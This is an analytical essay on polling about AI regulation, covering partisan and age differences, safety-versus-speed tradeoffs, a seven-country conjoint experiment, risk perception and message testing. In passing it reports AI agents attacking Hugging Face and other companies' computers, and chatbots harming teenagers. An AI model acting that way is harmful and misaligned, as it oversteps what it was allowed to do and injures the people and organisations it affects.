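| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI is developing "too fast", "too slow" or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | 76% / 54% too fast |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 30 September–5 October | Registered voters | Whether they support stricter government regulation of AI | Majorities of both parties in support | 80% / 61% in support |
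| Navigator | October | National sample | Whether they want more or less regulation of AI | 66% more, 12% less | 74% / 61% more |
| USC | October | 2,980 adults | Whether the government is doing too little to regulate AI | 76% too little | 86% / 68% too little |

USC's 76% is eight points above Annenberg's summer figure for almost the same question, a gap that is probably too large to be chance. Support may have grown in between, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and warnings about AI filled the news in September. But USC used a different panel and also asked about data centres, which are unpopular. If those questions came first, they could have made respondents more likely to favour regulation. The same pollster would have to find an eight-point rise in repeated polls before anyone could claim that support grew that much in three months.

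Annenberg asked the same people twice and found little change. The share answering "too little" rose by 2.5 points between the two rounds (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 7.2). Among the 1,241 people who answered both times, the rise was 3.4 points, which was also not statistically significant. Navigator reports a larger rise, of six points since December 2025. If each of its rounds had about 1,000 respondents, that would be only slightly more than chance could produce.

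Opinion on more concrete matters has changed faster. Opposition to a new data centre in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61% between Annenberg's two rounds. Reuters/Ipsos found that opposition to letting AI choose military targets grew from 49% in August 2025 to 57%, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). General support for regulation was already high before the events of 2026, so it had less room to grow.

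A total can stay stable even when people change their minds, if they do so in opposite directions. Annenberg checked for this by correlating each person's answers in the two rounds, where 1 means perfect consistency and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.64 for the effect people expected AI to have on the country and 0.55 for their view of local data centres. These attitudes were moderately stable, about as consistent as people's reports of how much they use AI (0.66). Annenberg did not publish the correlation for its regulation question, which would be the most direct evidence of whether the same people keep wanting more rules.

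### Why "too little", "urgent" and "too fast" differ

These results are not interchangeable, though campaigners often quote them as if they were. Someone who says that the government has done too little is comparing the amount of regulation they want with the amount they think exists. Their answer can change even if what they want doesn't, for example if Congress passes a law or they learn about one that already applies. The answer also doesn't show how much regulation they want, because a person who would be content with one labelling rule gives the same answer as a person who wants the government to license every large model.

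Fox News asked how urgent it is to address AI regulation, which is a question about timing. A software executive who wants Congress to override state laws next month could sincerely answer "extremely urgent." The 77% also doesn't measure how important AI is to respondents compared with other issues, since they didn't have to rank them.

"Too fast" is a judgement about the technology and the companies that build it. Many people who give that answer presumably want the government to slow AI development, but the question doesn't mention the government. A libertarian who distrusts both AI companies and the government could answer "too fast" and still oppose every bill in Congress to regulate AI.

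These differences show up in the results by age. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that people under 30 worried more about the speed of AI than people aged 60 or over. But older voters were more likely to tell Fox News that regulation was urgent, with 84% of those aged 65 and over saying so, compared with 69% of those under 30. In Annenberg's surveys, the share who said there was "too little" regulation hardly differed by age. It was 70% among people under 30 and 73% among those 65 and over in the spring, and 74% and 70% in the summer.

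USC also found little difference between age groups. Its published figures show 79% of older generations saying there is "too little" regulation of AI and 77% saying the same of data centres, compared with 74% and 75% of Gen Z and Millennials. But the overall figure for data centres was 78%, and an overall figure can't be higher than the figures for both groups. The two numbers for older generations are almost certainly swapped, which makes the comparison on AI 77% to 74%.

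The pattern may arise because many young people want companies to slow down but don't look to the government to make them. In an earlier Fox News survey (Balara, 2025, *Fox News Poll*), voters under 30 were more likely than the oldest voters to favour a careful approach to AI, and younger voters leaned towards letting the industry monitor its own products. Whatever the reason, a summary of recent polls could accurately describe young people as both the most worried about AI and the least keen on regulating it.

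### Where the parties agree and where they don't

Majorities of Democrats and Republicans want more regulation in every poll in the table that asked about it. The gap between the parties ranges from 13 points in Navigator's poll to 24 in Annenberg's spring round. The Republican majority in that round was narrow, at 53% of 510 people, with a margin of error of nearly six points accounting for weighting. Republican support was 58% by the summer and is above 60% in all three October polls, so the evidence for bipartisan support is now stronger than when Annenberg first claimed it.

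Independents' views are less clear. Annenberg reported in its press release that 72% of them answered "too little" in the spring, but its full results give 61%. The full results count people who gave no party affiliation as independents, which may explain the difference, and either way the group had only about 160 people. Navigator found that 56% of independents wanted more regulation, a smaller share than among Republicans. Showing that independents are the key constituency for AI laws would require a much larger sample.

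Many people who use AI often or like it also want more regulation, so support for regulation does not simply reflect dislike of AI. In USC's survey, 73% of daily users said the government was doing too little, close to the 76% among people who never use AI. Navigator found that 57% of people who say they love the technology support more regulation. In Annenberg's spring survey, 83% of people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative said "too little", as did 43% of those who expected it to be very positive.

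The parties disagree about some of what the rules should protect. Ortutay and Sanders report that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want the government to keep AI under human control and to protect workers. Republicans give more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to limiting environmental damage. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Democrats wanted limits on building data centres, compared with 43% of Republicans. Fox News found that six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. A bill that combined safety testing with environmental limits and an international agreement could easily lose Republicans who would have supported the testing.

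Part of the gap may also come from which party is in office. Asking whether "the government" has done enough invites Democrats to criticise a Republican administration and Republicans to defend it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of voters, including a third of Republicans, said the Trump administration was not taking AI risks seriously enough. To gauge how partisan the subject had become, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, but the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were only about ten points wider. With Democrats controlling Congress from January 2027, some Republicans may become less inclined to say that the government does too little.

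### Safety against speed and competition with China

Some pollsters have named a disadvantage of regulation in the question, most often that development would slow down or that China would gain ground.

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a 2025 survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank focused on technological rivalry between countries. Respondents chose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Keeping the rules had the support of 80% of respondents, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans, while 9% preferred faster development and 11% were unsure. The result is more persuasive than a similar figure from a safety campaign because a sponsor focused on international competition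 had no obvious reason to want it.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found even stronger support in late September for independent safety standards that might slow development. Other pollsters' results varied with the alternative they offered respondents.

| Poll | What respondents weighed against safety | For safety | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Slower AI development | 86% | 9% |
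| Gallup, 2025 | Slower AI development | 80% | 9% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Promoting innovation | 80% | 19% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China | 80% | 20% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | A country like China might take the lead | 43% | 33% |

The high figures at the top of the table are less impressive than they look, because people who already think AI is developing too fast don't see slower development as a drawback. AP-NORC found that 64% of adults think AI is developing too fast. In the Quinnipiac poll itself, 47% wanted companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. For those people, "even if it slows down AI development" describes a second benefit. The phrase tests support only among the minority who want AI to arrive quickly, and a good part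 of them must have accepted the standards too.

Other September polls also show that slowing AI is popular in itself. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow the technology but not stop it. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports that more than half of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll said a slowdown would be good. The preference for slowing AI over stopping it fits with the AI Policy Institute's finding that voters choose mandatory standards over a ban.

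Falling behind China in AI would matter to most Americans. In Gallup's survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If 80% want to keep safety rules and 79% want to be ahead, at least 59% must want both, and these aims might conflict. Gallup asked about speed but did not make respondents choose between the two. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, but how people rank this against safety is also unclear, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

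The December Fox News question mentioned China only as a reason for speed, and didn't tell people who chose the careful approach that it might mean losing the lead. Napolitan's question did raise that possibility, and support for regulation was far lower, though its harsher wording probably explains part of the drop. A Politico poll in September came closest to measuring the tradeoff between reducing the danger and keeping the lead. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same respondents were split over whether it would be acceptable to reduce that danger by slowing down and perhaps falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

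Opponents of a safety law can argue effectively that it would give China an advantage, and supporters should expect to hear this. Whether the argument is true depends on the bill. A requirement to publish test results might delay a developer by a few days, while a long halt to training could delay it by years. A voter who would reject the halt for fear of China may be quite happy to support the publishing requirement.

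### Costs that people would notice

"Slower development" is also vague, and nobody experiences it directly. A voter might feel differently about a rule if it delayed a cancer drug by two years, closed a local employer or added ten dollars to a monthly bill, but none of the polls described so far included specific trade-offs like these.

Their other results suggest that slower medical progress is the tradeoff people would mind most. Annenberg asked what effect people expected AI to have in thirteen areas over the next ten years. Medical research was the only one where optimists outnumbered pessimists, by 57% to 16%. Navigator also found that health and science was the most common reason for hope, which 50% of respondents picked when they could choose two. Only 12% of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to be good for jobs, and 58% expected it to be bad for them. A warning that regulation will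 destroy jobs is therefore likely to reach people who already expect AI to do so, whereas a warning about delayed cures concerns the one benefit most people expect.

Some people already think it would be wrong to give up such benefits. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 35.6% agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create AI, given what it might offer, and 49.5% disagreed that creating it would be wrong regardless of the benefits. These answers suggest that the benefits would matter to some respondents if a poll question mentioned them, but they don't show how many people would oppose a particular safety rule.

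Properly measuring what people would give up for government action on AI would take an experiment. A pollster could describe one rule, such as mandatory safety tests before release, and randomly assign respondents to different versions of it. One group would hear of no drawback, a second that the rule would delay new medical treatments by a year, a third that it would delay them by five years, and a fourth that it would raise the price of software by a stated amount. Because the assignment is random, any difference in support between the groups beyond sampling error would come from the drawbacks they heard about.

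Such an experiment needs a large sample. Suppose support without a stated cost is about 70%, and the pollster wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop of size *d*. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ *d*².

Reliably detecting a drop of five points takes about 1,320 people per group. A design effect of 1.7, about the same as Annenberg's, raises that to roughly 2,240 per group, or almost 9,000 across four groups. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people split four ways would reliably detect only a drop of about 15 points. If costs "made no difference" in a small poll, the sample may have been too small to detect one.

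The trade-offs would also have to be believable. No one knows how long a testing rule for frontier models would delay a drug, or whether it would delay one at all, so the experiment would measure what people say they would give up rather than a law's actual effects. People also tend to be more generous with hypothetical money than with their own. Even so, finding that support fell from 70% to 60% with a five-year delay would be better evidence of a firm majority than another poll in which 80% put safety first.

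### An experiment in seven countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the Swedish political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), is the most careful international study of these choices. It used a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate the effect of each feature separately. In December 2025, the survey firm Dynata recruited 14,239 adults from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country.

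Every proposal was a way of regulating AI, and it had three features:

- its purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI;
- either government authorities or technology firms would develop it;
- it would apply at either the national or the international level.

Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals on AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set, they read a short, balanced text on the benefits and risks. For each pair, they picked the proposal they preferred and then rated both from 1 to 7. Lundgren and Tallberg registered their main hypotheses in advance, which left them less room to look for patterns after the fact.

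They report the results as *marginal means*. The marginal mean of a feature is the share of proposals with that feature that respondents chose, averaged over every combination of the other features:

MM(safety) = E[*Y* | purpose = safety],

where *Y* is 1 if the respondent chose the proposal and 0 if not. Since people always chose exactly one proposal from a pair, a feature that had no influence would have a marginal mean of 0.5. The gap between safety and innovation was 12 percentage points, so respondents chose about 56% of the proposals aimed at safety and 44% of those aimed at innovation. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large, or three points each.

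The 56% understates how often safety won when it was really at stake, because in many pairs both proposals had the same purpose. The survey never paired a proposal with an identical one, so each faced one of seven others, three of which shared its purpose. In those pairs a safety proposal was bound to win half the time on average. If *p* is how often safety won against innovation directly, then

0.56 = (3/7 × 0.5) + (4/7 × *p*),

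which gives a *p* of about 0.6. By the same calculation, government rules beat company rules by roughly 53 to 47, as did international rules over national ones.

The experiment's 60–40 preference for safety is much weaker than Gallup's 80% to 9%, but the two results measure different things. In Gallup's question, safety was the only issue, while people in the experiment could also choose based on who made the rules or where they applied. The result would be 60% if 40% of people always chose safety, 20% always chose innovation, and the other 40% decided on other grounds and split evenly. It therefore doesn't mean that 60% of people prefer safety. Careless answers also pull the result towards an even split. A demanding attention check was failed by 39% of respondents, and preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

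The preference for safety is the most solid result. It was about the same in all three domains, regardless of the order in which people saw them. Respondents who thought AI risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to harm them personally, favoured safety more strongly. Left-right ideology made little difference, which is encouraging for anyone trying to build a coalition across parties.

The preference for government over companies is less robust. It appeared for policing and warfare but not for the workplace. It was also 4.0 points stronger in the second set of proposals respondents saw than in the first, and 2.9 points stronger in the third than in the first. Since the preference averaged only about three points overall, it must have been less than one point in the first set. Perhaps people formed a view as they went along, or became more consistent with practice. Either way, this experiment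 is weak evidence that people in general insist on government rules. The preference for international rules was modest for work and policing and clearer for warfare, where one country's weapons affect other countries.

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people who had high income, high education and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of these. The better-off group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government rules was 8.6 points stronger. They had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, legislators and their advisers, who mostly belong to the better-off group, may be poor judges of how much other people care about safety.

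### Britain, Germany, China and the rest

The same survey asked people how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. The average answer was above 4, the midpoint of the scale, in every country, but the kind of regulation people wanted differed between countries.

| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Safety over innovation | Government or firms | National or international | Approximate effective sample |
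|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Not statistically clear | Government | National | 1,930 |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Strong | Government | International | 440 |
| United States | 5.40 | Strong | Government | No clear preference | 1,910 |
| Germany | 5.30 | Strong | Government | International | 1,960 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Weaker | Firms, slightly | International | 1,180 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Weaker | No clear preference | International | 310 |
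| India | 4.77 | Modest | No clear preference | International | 310 |

The last column uses the published spread of the survey weights to estimate each sample's effective size, by the method applied earlier to YouGov's poll. The German, Chinese and American samples shrink little. The British, Indian and South African ones lose most of their effective size, because Dynata found few people with little education there and had to count some of them about sixteen or seventeen times. In India, 53% of respondents also failed the attention check. The British preference for safety is large enough to remain clear despite the smaller effective sample, but the Indian data are too weak to support a confident statement about opinion there.

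Small differences in the first column of numbers shouldn't carry much weight either. People in different countries use rating scales differently, and Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than others did. When Lundgren and Tallberg adjusted for age, education, income and attitudes, agreement was highest in Britain, not China. They regard the choices between proposals as better evidence, because someone who rates every proposal a six still has to pick one.

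British and German respondents wanted governments to make rules across borders with safety as the aim, which is roughly what the EU has tried to do. Chinese respondents favoured government control at the national level, and their preference for safety fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.072). Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may put more weight on growth. The survey also couldn't rule out that some respondents in an authoritarian state were reluctant to favour any other authority over their own government.

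American respondents wanted safety and government rules but had no clear preference between national and international ones. That matches the Fox News poll from May, in which 51% of voters wanted to coordinate with other countries and 49% wanted to act independently. Gallup had found much more support for cooperation, with 61% wanting to work with allies and only 14% wanting the United States to work alone. But Gallup asked about developing AI technology, and sharing that work with friendly countries is easier to accept than sharing authority over the rules.

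Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy is far from what the public wants, because it combines innovation, self-regulation and national flexibility. Events in September 2026 partly support this. Claims Journal reports that the White House agreed with AI companies on voluntary safety measures instead of new federal rules. But most of the mismatch comes from the public's preference for safety over innovation. The administration's supporters could reply that the experiment never told respondents what they would give up for safety. No proposal was described as raising prices, delaying treatments or giving China an advantage. Each of the three features had only two settings, so respondents could not choose a little more safety and slightly less innovation. Every proposal was also a form of regulation, so they could not choose to have none.

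The study covers work, policing and warfare, which include several current harms and one grave use of AI. It leaves out chatbots that injure children, AI-assisted fraud, engineered pathogens and the loss of control over advanced systems, so it provides only limited evidence about a comprehensive law. The fieldwork took place in December 2025, before the attacks by AI agents that prompted much of the activity in Congress. People who see more risk in AI also put more weight on safety, so the same experiment might well produce a larger gap today.

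## Finding out which risks people want dealt with first

Knowing that most people want more regulation doesn't tell a legislator which problem to take up first. Pollsters often try to find out by asking how "concerned" people are about each risk, but that word can cover at least four things:

- how likely people think a harm is;
- how bad it would be if it happened;
- how much it worries them;
- whether it would move them to act, for example by writing to a representative.

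A bookkeeper at a furniture company who has a teenage son might be almost certain that AI will fill the internet with fake videos. She might think an engineered pandemic would be far worse, but doubt that it will happen. She might worry most about her own job, yet the only AI story that ever made her think of phoning her representative might be about a boy who died after months of talking to a chatbot. She would sincerely name a different risk depending on whether she was asked which is most likely, which would be worst, which worries her most, or which might move her to contact her representative. A campaigner could pick whichever answer suited the campaign.

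YouGov regularly asks Americans how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could reasonably answer "very concerned", because the outcome would be so terrible, or "not very concerned", because it probably won't happen.

### Likelihood and severity

Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked about likelihood and severity separately. In October 2023 they surveyed 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts who had published at one of the three leading machine-learning conferences. Both groups rated the same 18 scenarios, which included biased hiring tools, lost privacy, terrorist attacks and human extinction. Respondents used one slider, from 0 to 100%, to rate how likely each scenario was "in the next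 decade or two", and another, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", to rate how much damage it would do.

Both groups thought the existential scenarios (an AI dystopia, the collapse of civilisation and extinction) were much less likely than the other risks but much more damaging. The estimated differences were −1.489 for likelihood and +0.958 for impact, presumably in log-odds, the usual scale for models of this kind. If the other risks averaged 60 on both sliders, differences of that size would put the existential ones at about 25 for likelihood and 80 for impact.

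Multiplying the two ratings isn't a reliable way to rank the risks. In this example it would put the ordinary risks first, with a score of 36 against 20 for the existential ones. The impact slider stops at "catastrophic", so someone who gives a severe recession a 60 can give extinction at most 100, though they surely believe extinction would be more than twice as bad.

Voters rated the risks as both more likely and more damaging than experts did. The gap was especially large for misuse, such as terrorists building AI weapons, but voters also thought existential risks were more likely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether the voters were too alarmed or the experts too relaxed. Voters who thought misuse was likely often expected geopolitical trouble too, and those who expected geopolitical trouble often expected catastrophe. Many of them may see present and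 catastrophic risks as parts of one problem.

Respondents also said who should manage the risks. More than half of voters and more than half of experts chose international treaties and organisations, an option that also included non-governmental organisations. About 26% of voters and 15% of experts chose technology companies. Voters supported slowing or pausing development more than experts did.

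These results are a rough baseline. The researchers emailed 8,000 experts to get 120, so people with strong views may be over-represented. The voters came from an online platform, and the weighting had a design effect of 2.8, which reduces the 396 usable responses to an effective sample of about 140. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that governments should balance their efforts across all the classes of risk. That may be good advice, but the ratings don't establish it, because nobody in the survey had to choose between risks.

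### How worry has changed since 2023

YouGov asked 20,810 adults its extinction question in April 2023 and asked it again that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs reported the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives two later results.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
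| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Concern fell by ten points, then rose by seven between late 2024 and June 2025. The polls from those two dates each had about 1,100 respondents, so the rise is slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the figures for September 2026 at 61% and 44%. A legislator who presents a bill mainly as protection against extinction can therefore expect less agreement across the parties than in 2023.

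Other recent polls give very different totals because their questions differed. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled a few months earlier thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. People can be concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival without thinking extinction is likely. Adding Quinnipiac's 73% to the end of YouGov's series would suggest an enormous rise in fear, much of it due to the wording.

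People also hold some of these beliefs loosely. Android Central (2025) covered a Yahoo/YouGov poll under a headline that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. In the same poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Both could be true, since people could do terrible damage with a less intelligent system, but many respondents had probably not reconciled the two.

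In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Even so, most Americans told CBS News in the same month that they worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

Many more people worry about present harms than about extinction. In a June 2025 YouGov poll, 63% were very concerned about misleading audio and video deepfakes, and 16% were very concerned about AI ending the human race. In a March 2026 YouGov poll about technology in general, between 79% and 84% were concerned about its effects on misinformation, personal privacy and children's development, while 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

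Expectations about jobs have worsened. Pew Research Center found that the share of adults who expect AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Gallup (2026) found a rise from 73% to 79% in one year on a similar question. General concern about AI rose earlier and then levelled off. The share of adults who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in summer 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

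Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, but they are much less worried about their own. Among employed adults, 24% were concerned in 2023 that AI might make their job obsolete, 21% in 2025 and 30% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). In polls compared by YouGov, the share of workers who expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025.

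### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts people

Some researchers who work on present harms argue that warnings about extinction divert attention from discrimination, misinformation and other damage that AI already does. According to one version of this *distraction hypothesis*, reading about catastrophe makes individuals care less about present harms.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of existential risk draws people's attention away from AI's immediate harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

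Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate risks, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study they rated AI's "capability", or how likely they thought AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. The researchers realised that this question might mix likelihood with impact, so they asked about each separately in the second study. The third study used all three measures. The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines, as a difference from the control group. An asterisk marks effects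 that remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
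| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. Even if none of the effects were real, you would still expect three or four to pass the usual 5% test by luck.

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't appear to distract them from immediate harms. Distraction would have lowered their ratings of those harms, but six of the seven estimates for them are positive. The only negative one is the −0.42 for impact in the second study.

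That result just missed significance after the adjustment (*p* = 0.051), and the larger third study did not reproduce it. The third study's 95% confidence interval for impact, calculated from the published *p*-value, runs from about −0.18 to +0.40, which excludes a fall as large as 0.42. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, with an interval of roughly −0.36 to +0.05. These results rule out a large distraction effect but not a very small one.

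The experiments are good evidence that reading about catastrophe doesn't make people care much less about present harms. But they measured people's views straight after a handful of headlines, so they can't show what years of such coverage would do. Participants also rated each risk separately and could rate all of them highly, whereas a legislature has limited time. The experiments did not test critics' separate claim that catastrophic risk distracts institutions such as parliaments and funders.

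Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people are "much more concerned" with immediate risks than with existential ones, but their measures support a narrower claim. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely and AI was more capable of causing them, but rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about the same. In the 2023 survey, by contrast, voters thought existential risks were much more damaging. The results may differ because the two teams described the risks differently and used different scales.

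### What would move people to act

Campaigners want to know which AI risk would get someone to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested this on 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

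They used a method called *maximum difference scaling*. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. A simple score for a message is

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also scored very well, with the most consistent results across the three messages, and weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. Respondents more often picked messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk ranked last.

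The method forces people to choose, so nobody can rate everything as important. But because each question produces one winner and one loser, the scores are only relative. They can't show whether all six themes would move people to act, or none would. The researchers also measured only what people thought would move them, and didn't observe anyone signing or writing anything.

Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that left someone unsure what was real, lowered the mental health average, which would otherwise have been about zero. Existential risk might also have scored higher with better-written messages, though its low scores were fairly consistent across the population. It ranked last or second-to-last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The paper's abstract overstates this by calling it the lowest-performing theme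 "across all demographics".

The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They have a stake in the subject and say openly that they want to mobilise the public. They also say that warnings of extinction moved them to act, so they would not have hoped for existential risk to do poorly. But the Seismic Foundation had already identified jobs and children as promising themes in a June 2025 survey, before its staff helped write the messages for this test. An independent team should repeat the test with messages written by advocates for each theme.

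### Why extinction messages might do badly

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations, and acknowledge that nobody has directly tested them for AI.

It has been suggested that messages about extinction did badly because people avoid reminders of their own death, but this probably isn't the main reason. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, and they did better. The focus groups also kept returning to the deaths of two teenagers who had used chatbots, so death itself didn't put people off the subject.

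Another suggestion is that people underestimate exponential growth, which makes rapid AI progress seem unrealistic. This might explain why some people dismiss extinction, but many others take it seriously and still give AI a low priority. In the poll that Jain describes, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, and 25% thought so but didn't name AI as one of their top two issues. So only about 2% of voters thought extinction likely and named AI, which is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely. Among all voters, 6% named AI, so thinking extinction likely made little difference to whether people named it.

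The remaining explanation, that people respond best to things that relate to their own lives, fits the results on jobs badly, though it does fit a parent who worries about a chatbot. People aged 65 and over, many of them retired, responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children. People without children ranked the children theme second. Most workers don't expect to lose their own jobs to AI, so much of the response to the jobs messages was probably concern for other people.

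A simpler possibility is that people act when they can see what their action might achieve. A parent can picture a law that keeps children off certain chatbots, but may not see how a letter to a representative could help prevent extinction. The message test didn't measure this. This explanation also doesn't fully account for the success of the jobs theme, because people in the focus groups rarely connected their own risk of losing work with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

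The test took place nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion because people remembered Hiroshima and the Second World War. By the same reasoning, warnings about losing control of AI could become more persuasive once people have seen it happen on a small scale.

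### Why most people still want human control

Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten American adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same about protecting workers. Existential risk can still come last in a message test.

Respondents to that poll could rate both aims as very important, and at least six in ten must have done so, but the message test would have made them choose. "Human control" is also much broader than preventing extinction. It could mean that a person reviews a loan refusal, that a soldier approves a target, or that engineers can shut down a system that is attacking other companies' computers.

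People can also want the government to prevent something they would never campaign about. Few voters write to their representatives about the safety of nuclear power plants, but most would be appalled to learn that nobody inspected the plants. That is a sensible attitude to an unlikely disaster. A poor score in a message test is therefore weak evidence that the public would object to rules on catastrophic risk.

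### Ordering and emphasis in a law

A legislator who wants public attention has good reason to begin with jobs and children, and can then raise catastrophic risk with little risk of making people care less about present harms. Weapons and attacks on infrastructure are probably a better way to introduce catastrophic risk than extinction. More people worry about human misuse than about autonomous agents, and messages about weapons did better than messages about existential risk, particularly among Trump voters. Weapons and infrastructure attacks are also closer to what a statute such as California's covers.

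However, the emphasis has to match what the bill does. A requirement to test frontier models for their ability to help design a pathogen won't protect accountants' jobs. If a legislator presents it as job protection, voters who supported it for that reason can fairly complain when layoffs continue.

None of this evidence justifies ranking statutory duties by popularity, or leaving out catastrophic risk because the public ranks it low. How likely a harm is depends on the technology and the people using it, and voters' estimates are a poor substitute for technical evidence. Voters have a stronger claim to be heard on how to weigh one kind of harm against another, such as a small chance of many deaths against the certainty of widespread fraud.

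A pollster could ask people which risks they want dealt with first by having them divide 100 hours of a regulator's time among several harms. Every respondent would first read the same short description of each harm, including an expert estimate of its likelihood where one exists. Someone who gives 60 hours to fraud and chatbots combined and 40 to engineered pathogens tells a legislator more about their priorities than someone who says they are "very concerned" about all three.

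## Judging whether support changes votes and laws

Even a large majority in favour matters little to a legislator if few people act on the issue, and for most of 2026 few Americans named AI among their main concerns. AI became a campaign issue largely through data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Someone who votes against having one nearby isn't necessarily voting for safety tests.

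### Where AI ranks among people's concerns

The strictest measure of salience is a question with no list of answers, because people have to think of the issue themselves. Every month Gallup asks adults to name the country's most important problem. The closest category to AI in Gallup (2026) is "advancement of computers/technology". In April 1% of people gave an answer in that category, and less than half a percent did in every other month from January to July. In July that was fewer than about six of the 1,200 people interviewed. The category may miss some concern about AI, since Gallup could have counted "AI is taking our jobs" under unemployment, but only 1 to 3% named unemployment.

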